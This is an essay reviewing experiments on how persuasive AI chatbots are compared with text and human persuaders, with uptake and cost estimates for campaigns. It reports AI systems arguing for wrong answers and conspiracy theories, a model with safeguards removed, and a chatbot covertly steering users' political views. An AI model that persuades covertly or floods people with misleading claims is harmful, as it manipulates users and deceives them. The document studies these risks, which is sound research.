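### Chatbots that choose from the same material

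Some of the cleanest tests predate large language models. In 2022, Sacha Altay, Hugo Mercier and colleagues reported an experiment on genetically modified food. One group used a chatbot with prepared answers, where they could pick the objections that concerned them and read a rebuttal to each. Another group could read the same arguments and rebuttals all at once. Both groups became much more favourable to genetically modified food than people who saw neither, and the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the full text.

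This fits the bus lane example, where conversation had an advantage because the leaflet had room for only three objections. When a text covers every common objection, the only advantage of conversation is that people don't have to read the parts that don't apply to them.

In 2025, Neil Sehgal and colleagues compared a modern chatbot that used motivational interviewing with a single AI-written message, among Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Both groups had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting. Each approach raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100. The chatbot did no better, although people spent roughly three and a half minutes longer with it. Stated intentions only weakly predict who takes a test, but this limitation applies equally to both groups.

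The essay and chat experiment by Alavi and colleagues, described earlier, also held the facts constant. People who chatted rated the arguments only slightly more convincing than essay readers did (4.1 versus 3.9 out of 5), and the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. The small Hebrew-language experiment by Havin and Kleinman also found little difference between chats and short paragraphs.

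*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates of the gap between AI and human persuasion, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Five estimates came from conversations and seven from single messages, and the format made no clear difference to the gap. This doesn't show that conversation and text are equally persuasive. If conversations with either AI or humans moved people 10 points and messages from either moved them 5, the gap would be zero in both formats, even though conversation was twice as persuasive.

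### The conspiracy dialogues

The best-known experiments on AI conversations about belief did not include a group that read one-way text. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect had not faded two months later. Each participant first described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, so the AI could address that evidence over three rounds of conversation. The control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

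Conspiracy theories suit responsive dialogue because believers in the same theory can rely on quite different evidence. A general debunking article may not mention the detail that persuaded a particular reader. The lasting effect is also unusual, because factual corrections in the 2020 election experiments lost half their effect within a week.

But the control group shows only that the conversation's content mattered. An article on the same theory, or one written to answer the participant's stated evidence, might have worked as well. In the researchers' later experiments, the conversations had little effect when the AI could not use facts and evidence. Like the British results, this suggests that the information was what persuaded people, and a well-targeted text can supply information too.

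### Whether dose explains the disagreement

The table sets out how closely each experiment matched its text with its dialogue.

| Experiment | One-way text | Dialogue | Facts matched? | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 200 words, about a minute | 7 turns, 9 minutes | No | Dialogue ahead by 2.9 and 3.6 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | Similar arguments | No clear difference |
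| Walter, second experiment | Ten arguments | Short live chat | Same list, but the AI used only part of it | No clear difference |
| Altay and colleagues | All the arguments and rebuttals | Chatbot offering the same ones | Yes | No clear difference |
| Sehgal and colleagues | One message, at least 3 minutes | About 3.5 minutes longer | No | No clear difference |
| Alavi and colleagues | Essay with five facts | Chat with the same facts, up to 25 minutes | Yes | More felt the topic mattered, but no more intended to act |
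| Havin and Kleinman | Short paragraph | Chat on Telegram | No | No clear difference |

Dialogue had a clearly larger effect on opinions than text only when the text was very short and the conversation took about nine times as long. When readers had all the facts, dialogue had no detectable additional effect on opinions or intentions. This pattern favours the view that conversation mainly adds time, attention and information.

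The number of facts probably can't explain the whole British gap, however. The conversations averaged 5.6 checkable claims, which at 0.3 points each would account for only about 1.7 points, even if the 200-word message had contained no claims. The gaps were 2.9 and 3.6 points. This calculation is rough, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model, and a claim may be more persuasive when it answers something the person has just said. But something else seems to have contributed, such as attention, repetition or replies that fitted the person.

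Time alone is unlikely to explain the rest of the difference. Participants in Sehgal's study spent longer with the chatbot but were no more persuaded, and the longest British conversations were among the less persuasive ones. Attention is a more likely explanation, because people who have to type replies can't skim, whereas people paid to read a message can click past it.

The size of the experiments also matters when reading the last column. Even if Walter's opinion question were as precise as the British one, the margin of error for his groups would be more than 2 points either way, so his experiment could miss a gain of 3 points. The smallest experiments could have missed much larger gains. But chance should favour conversation in some experiments and text in others, and the small experiments that used the same facts in both don't lean towards conversation on opinions, with the text doing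 best in Walter's.

Conversation may have a clearer advantage in how people see their opponents. In the classroom experiment by Argyle and colleagues, only the two conversations made people more willing to see those who disagreed as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, none of the approaches clearly did. In Walter's second experiment, only people who talked to the AI became more likely to think their opponents shared their moral values, by about 3 points out of 100. These effects are small and inconsistent, and the AI used tolerance as one of its arguments about the classroom.

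In the British experiments, the texts were shorter than the conversations they were compared with. Researchers could cheaply match the length by adding a group in which each person reads the transcript of someone else's conversation. They would also need to question everyone again a month later, because conversation's lead over text had almost disappeared by then.

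## AI and human conversation partners compared

Researchers can also test what makes a conversation persuasive by keeping the format the same and changing the partner. If persuasion depends mainly on warmth or on understanding people, skilled humans should be more persuasive than an AI system. The AI system should be more persuasive if the amount of relevant information matters most, because it can supply information on almost any topic and writes faster than people can type.

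Early comparisons set AI systems against amateurs. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* describes one in which GPT-4 received personal details about its opponents and did better than human debaters in 64.4 per cent of the debates with a clear result. Human debaters who received the same details gained little from them. This suggested that the AI's strength was fitting arguments to a person, but later and larger experiments point to a different strength.

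### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, each persuadee rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly chosen persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. The control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

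The researchers recruited skilled persuaders as well as 132 ordinary online workers. They selected the best 87 people from a tournament in which 1,154 workers had held 9,475 persuasive conversations. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All but the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

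| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had almost twice the effect of ordinary workers, so human skill clearly matters. But even the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in the first two experiments. The estimation method pulls unusual results towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. When the researchers removed this adjustment, three of 318 estimates were clearly above the AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

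The canvassers were professionals earning £140 an hour, but they did only about as well as the tournament winners. They had learned their trade through spoken conversation and had to type in this study.

In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

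The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This result is consistent with the video-call experiment on listening, but it is weaker evidence because the persuaders chose their own approach. A University of British Columbia researcher noticed a similar contrast in conversations about subjects such as going vegan. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), the human persuaders were better at asking questions, while GPT-4 wrote eight sentences to their two, gave practical details such as vegan brands, and agreed with people more often.

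### Donations, and opinions months later

In the fourth experiment, each persuadee received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human fundraisers came from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control chat, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The model was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

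The people being persuaded also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. But people who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything, so these ratings don't show that empathy led to the donations. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment on the doorstep.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the persuadees again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, people received a fresh £1, and having talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not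 detectably increase the share they gave.

The AI seems to have kept a larger share of its effect than the human partners did (14 per cent against 5), but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human one, which counts against the worry that an AI sending long messages instantly may leave people little time to think. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, opinions formed without much thought should fade faster. The persistence of the AI's effect also suggests that people were not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

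### What happened when the AI slowed down

In the test described earlier, the AI did as well as the coached debaters when it was limited to their length and speed. The estimated difference was zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Claim density, the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After accounting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between human and AI persuaders.

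They offer three possible reasons why more claims might persuade more people:

- Each claim may add a little.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.
- People may treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

In the second case, a persuader could make many points instead of asking questions. Tom had to find out that Grace was worried about the nurse's parking, but a persuader who can make 37 points might cover parking without asking.

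The result for the slowed-down AI does not fit this account neatly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6, or 54 per cent, so they made only four or five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. When the AI went from 37 claims to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points each time the number halved. At that rate, it should have beaten the debaters by more than 3 points. Either good debaters persuade more with each claim, or slowing the AI down also made it less persuasive in some other way.

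People's ratings suggest that giving less information was the slower AI's main disadvantage, but not its only one. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 7 points, but people rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human.

### Evidence that volume isn't everything

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. One topic was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, which canvassers had also discussed in the video-call experiment. In the first of two experiments, conversations with AI models raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the case. The person in the video could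 not reply to viewers, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, so this is another comparison between a long conversation and a short message.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion on a $15 minimum wage by 16.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 14.5, Google's Gemini 3 by 13.6 and xAI's Grok 4 by 10.7. The gap between the strongest and weakest model was about as large as the gap between AI and the canvassers, even though all four models could write quickly and at length. Chen and colleagues did not count claims, so Claude may have made more of them than the other models.

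Some of the models also received the fact-focused instruction that had worked best in the British experiments. Overall, the instruction made no difference, though it seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little and cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In an analysis of 4,790 conversations, people whose AI partner relied more on named sources and numbers did not change their views more. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, were associated with the largest shifts.

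An AI may suggest phoning a representative because the person has already changed their mind, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. The result on sources also doesn't directly contradict the British one, since a persuader can make many factual claims without naming a source. But the randomised experiment with the instructions shows that telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive.

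Confident language is another possible explanation for AI's advantage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often. When the researchers analysed several features of the text together, including length, only the use of such words helped explain Claude's advantage. Their participants were answering quiz questions, where a confident tone may suggest that someone knows the answer. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used such words less often than people did, and allowing for this did not reduce its advantage.

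### True claims and false ones

In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, explaining 89 per cent of the variation compared with 75 per cent. If making more claims is more persuasive, a persuader who makes things up has an advantage. People also seemed unable to detect false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought their partner had lied.

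Quizzes let researchers directly measure the harm from misleading persuasion. Liu and colleagues paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Most had a chat partner, either Claude or a person paid to persuade them. For each question, the software randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

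| Chat partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than human partners at both helping and misleading people, but its advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than a human partner. This lead fell by about a point with each question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had seen through one of its misleading arguments followed it less often afterwards (60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent). Seeing through a human partner's misleading argument did not have this effect.

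People seem to learn to distrust an AI that misleads them, at least when they can catch it. Those who see through a bad argument probably know more, and so might follow any partner less, but the same drop did not appear with human partners. A later test with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline. DeepSeek was not clearly more persuasive than people overall, so a fast, wordy AI doesn't always have the advantage.

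In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between these effects was too small to show that either side had an advantage. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results, because its safeguards did not stop it from promoting the theories. People rated the AI that promoted a theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

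The experiment poses a problem for the idea that listeners filter out bad information. In Mercier's account, listeners accept good reasons, and invented evidence looks like a good reason to someone who can't check it. But the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could convert a firm sceptic.

True claims did have some advantages over false ones. Sixteen per cent of people moved 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Arguing against a theory also made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while promoting a theory did little to increase sharing.

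Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points but left the effect of arguing against one at 11. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the AI with this instruction did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. In the others, it could still mislead people with true facts taken out of context. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 increased belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other way, and belief fell 14 points. How persuasive a model is when arguing for a false theory therefore depends heavily on what its developer allows it to write.

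### Arguing back

People may also behave differently towards a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI system wrote all the replies and argued against each person's opinion, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more.

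People argued back less with AI partners than with human ones. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its opinions as fixed. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying when they think they can't. Arguing back also reminds people why they hold their view, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

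Three changes weakened or removed the AI's advantage, and all fit this explanation. Tomaino reports that the advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, and when the researchers asked them to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants received a one-way message and could not argue. This reverses Mercier and Sperber's argument for conversation, since the AI benefited when people kept their objections to themselves or never thought of any.

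Other research on labels gives a mixed picture:

- Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to messages opposing their views if they thought an AI had written them. They saw AI as better informed and less intent on persuading them.
- In an experiment that a researcher describes in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, labelling the source as ChatGPT neither helped nor hurt, while people who believed it was a human expert changed their beliefs more.
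- PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognise the AI as an AI.

The topic may explain some of the disagreement. Most people can argue about morning exercise, but few can readily answer a detailed rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, so a label may have less arguing to suppress in the second case.

Tomaino's result also suggests that some of the 4.2 points the AI lost when it slowed down could come from greater resistance rather than missing facts. People found the slower AI more human, and if they took it for a person, they may have argued back more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people who they were talking to, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. Repeating it with a clear label on both versions would separate them.

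### Using human persuaders as a guide to AI

Experiments with human persuaders mostly compare people who differ in warmth, skill, stories or script. Within that range, their results are a reasonable guide to AI persuasion. Sympathetic listening has added little for either human or AI persuaders, and the effects of both fade. But canvassers don't make 37 checkable claims in a conversation, so human results are little help in predicting the effect of that volume. A prediction of AI persuasion based on the debaters' 8 points would have been about a third too low.

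One objection is that text chats with strangers leave out the strengths of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor, or to experienced salespeople and negotiators. Tom lives two streets from Grace and will still be there when the bus lane opens, so he risks his reputation in the neighbourhood in a way that an AI system can't. Grace has reason to take that into account when she decides whether to believe him.

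Typing also handicaps people. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while most people speak at around 150. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A debater could speak about 1,500 words in ten minutes, close to the roughly 1,900 the AI wrote in a typical chat. A talking AI would not have this speed advantage, because it can't usefully talk faster than people can listen.

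A persuader's presence may add less than people expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text. But video is also one-way, and watching someone on a screen is different from being in the same room. None of these experiments compared an AI with a person in spoken conversation at the same pace, or with a persuader the listener already knew.

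## Do the effects hold outside paid studies?

Most of the AI experiments described so far paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Outside these studies, a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot unpaid, and a company that wanted to sway its users would probably try to do so unnoticed. Recent studies have begun to measure how much of the persuasive effect remains under these conditions.

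### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's original view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

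| Kind of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert group shows what someone who secretly controlled a chatbot could achieve while people used it for their own purposes. The open conversation resembles the usual survey experiment and also tests whether these participants could be persuaded. One conversation moved them 21 points, so the covert effect can't be small merely because they were unusually stubborn.

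Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. These experiments measure the effect on people who have already agreed to talk, which most of the public may never do.

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were the same size and people's earlier answers explained half the variation in their later ones, the margin of error would be about ±0.06 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, an effect much above 0.1 is unlikely.

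### Whether the dose was too weak

The covert chatbot may have had few chances to persuade anyone, since people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If only one participant in ten ever raised the subject, dividing the effect by the share reached, as in the canvassing studies, gives 0.34 standard deviations among those people, almost the same as the open conversation's effect. The arguments would then have worked well on the few who heard them. If everyone raised the subject every week, the arguments must have been weak. Either way, a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up has little influence on its users as a whole.

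A bolder operator could make the chatbot raise the subject itself. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an AI system told to hide its aim still got many people to choose sponsored books. But everyone in that experiment had come to choose a book, so the result suggests only that hidden persuasion can work when a conversation is already about the choice in question. People asking for recipes would probably notice if a chatbot kept steering them towards tax policy.

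The timing also favoured the open conversation, which came at the end of the eight weeks, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade. In the British experiments, conversations kept about 40 per cent of their effect after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

### How many people accept a political chat

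Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people through ads on Meta's platforms. An ad that simply invited people to talk to a chatbot cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. A second ad, which offered $1 for a conversation, reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

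Discussions of AI persuasion sometimes quote the figure that 73 of about 8,000 people, or 0.9 per cent, talked to a political chatbot. That figure comes from the second ad, which offered people money. The rate was probably lower without payment. If each view of the two ads cost the same, about 17,000 people saw the unpaid one, and 0.3 per cent of them wrote anything. A university ran both ads, and Chen and colleagues point out that people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other senders.

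In the 2026 American midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used AI systems to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these systems work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel that his campaign had listened to them.

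Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign's report that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 10,000 people would produce about 170 replies and 17 to 34 conversations lasting an hour or more. The reply rate may also overstate uptake, since some people may have written back only to complain.

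Low uptake may partly reflect a dislike of being persuaded by a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a person or a chatbot had contacted them about an issue on behalf of a campaign. In some versions, the contact tried to change their opinion. People judged the outreach more harshly when it aimed to persuade them, and also when an AI system carried it out.

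Shoppers seem more willing to talk. When website visitors were offered a chat with the AI sales agent Javo, 8 per cent sent it a message, several times the share of people who replied to the campaign's texts.

### Conversations during real elections

The best-known evidence on AI and voting comes from a study that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and explained their preferences. They then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates and had received their explanations. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was an AI.

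Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That is roughly four times the average effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Trump. (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* swaps the two figures, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* matches AEI.) The effects were weaker a month later but still detectable.

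In Canada and Poland, which held national elections in 2025, the shifts were about 10 points. American voters had probably heard so much about Trump and Harris that there was less left to tell them.

The chatbots' four-to-one advantage over advertisements may partly reflect much greater exposure, and it also depends on the subject. Smithsonian Magazine reports that video ads about policies had an effect of around 4.5 points, more than the chatbots achieved with American voters. The participants were also recruited, so the study measures what a chatbot can do once someone is talking to it. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand calls getting people to engage a high bar.

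People can change their opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. This makes it less likely that participants only reported new attitudes in the survey without holding them, although they had again agreed to take part in a study.

### AI phone calls

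In a 2026 *PNAS* study of about 4,300 American adults, researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested persuasion in spoken calls with an AI system. The Russian newspaper *Век* describes the calls in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). Software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4o composed a reply, and a synthetic voice read it aloud. The system asked for the person's view on either defence spending or aid to the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Each call lasted two to three minutes.

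On average, people moved towards the position the AI system argued for, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. The researchers used 14 voices, and men's and women's voices were about equally persuasive.

At ordinary speaking speed, the two sides of a three-minute call say about 450 words in total, less than a quarter of what AI persuaders wrote in a typical text conversation. The AI system can therefore persuade people without presenting a large number of facts, at least immediately after the call.

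The researchers told participants in advance that they would be dealing with an AI system, so the experiment doesn't show how many strangers would answer the phone and stay on the line. Campaign callers already reach few voters, and some of those voters would hang up on an AI.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated what campaigns would pay to persuade voters with chatbots and with advertisements. They first ran two survey experiments using versions of Anthropic's Claude. In the first, on whether undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college fees, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher telling a story each raised support by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of the increase remained in both groups.

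If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, a campaign gains one supporter for every 20 conversations. Conversations cost $2.64 each through the paid ad on Meta, or $53 per supporter, and $3.68 each through the unpaid one, or $74 per supporter. Recruiting through Prolific, a company that pays people to take surveys, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per supporter.

To estimate the cost of advertising, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable ad on YouTube. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest, which cuts the 5-point effect to 0.05 points. A campaign would then need 2,000 views to gain one supporter, which would cost $100 at five cents a view.

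Chatbots look cheaper than the advertisement only because the calculation removes 99 per cent of the advertisement's effect and none of the chatbots'. If the advertisement kept 14 per cent of its effect, the experts' median answer, it would cost about $7 per supporter, far less than any of the conversations. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per supporter.

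The chatbot's effect probably shrinks less, because someone who answers an ad for a political chat has chosen to pay attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific volunteers, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect.

Newer models would lower the chatbot's cost per supporter. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, AI models shifted support for the same policy by 20 points instead of 13. If the effect lasted equally well, conversations would cost roughly $30 to $50 per supporter. All these figures are for winning support for a policy, which is easier than getting someone to vote for a different candidate.

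It is harder to buy more conversations than more ad views. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, so conversations with all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters, even using the lowest expert estimate. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults might gain 57,000 supporters.

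### From replies to an electorate

The table shows the average shift in a population that the earlier formula gives for the measured uptake figures, assuming each AI conversation has the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues found after five weeks.

| Contact | Share who engage | Lasting effect on them (points) | Average shift among everyone contacted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad for a chat, unpaid | 0.3% (estimated) | 5 | 0.02 |
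| Ad for a chat, $1 offered | 0.9% | 5 | 0.04 |
| AI text messages | 1.7% | 5 | 0.09 |
| Unskippable video ad, lowest expert estimate | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unskippable video ad, median expert estimate | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In a district with 300,000 voters, texting everyone would bring 5,100 replies and about 255 new supporters. That could decide a very close race, but most races aren't that close. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes everyone who replied had a full conversation. A campaign that started early would lose more of the effect, since little of it remains after five to ten months.

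Higher uptake could increase the average effect much more than a more persuasive model would. Even if every conversation had a lasting effect of 10 points, texting would shift the average by only 0.17 points. If a third of voters replied, a lasting effect of 5 points would shift it by about 1.7 points.

### Whether uptake will stay low

Several writers expect the difficulty of getting people's attention to keep limiting AI persuasion. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading someone is the easy part, getting their attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli, drawing on real-world experience, similarly argues that participants in experiments volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their beliefs strongly, whereas a canvasser has to speak before the door closes.

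He also looks for signs of AI persuasion in election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of it. Yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversation, because the ads were one-way messages and a gain of a tenth of a point would be too small to detect given a four-point polling error. Still, the results make a very large effect unlikely.

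His evidence from foreign influence campaigns has a similar limit. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was responding. They failed to find an audience, so they provide little evidence of how persuasive their arguments were.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader in persuasive ability. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and attracting attention, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. But he notes that experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethical rules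 limit what researchers can let it say. The secret Zurich experiment on Reddit was not limited in this way, and it persuaded unpaid users, though they had asked others to challenge their opinions.

The main counterargument is that people who already use chatbots don't have to be recruited. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me who to vote for"), points out that millions of people in France consult chatbots every day, for work, everyday organisation and even their private lives. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has started the political conversation themselves, which removes the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe.

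*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models clearly moved people towards a position when researchers had instructed them to argue for it. Ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had said would matter. Everyday use is therefore a greater concern if a company, a government or someone else who controls the model deliberately steers it.

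Even the 1-point covert effect could then matter more than the 21-point effect of an open conversation. Suppose half of all adults used a chatbot that secretly favoured a policy, and half of those users opposed the policy. If the 1-point effect is real, average support would rise by 0.25 points, almost three times the estimate for campaign texts. An operator would need to control a very popular chatbot and keep the steering secret from journalists, researchers and its own staff.

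The eight-week experiment covered one economic policy, which may rarely have come up in participants' chats. People probably ask chatbots about candidates much more often in the weeks before an election, and no comparable experiment has measured the effect of covert steering during that period.
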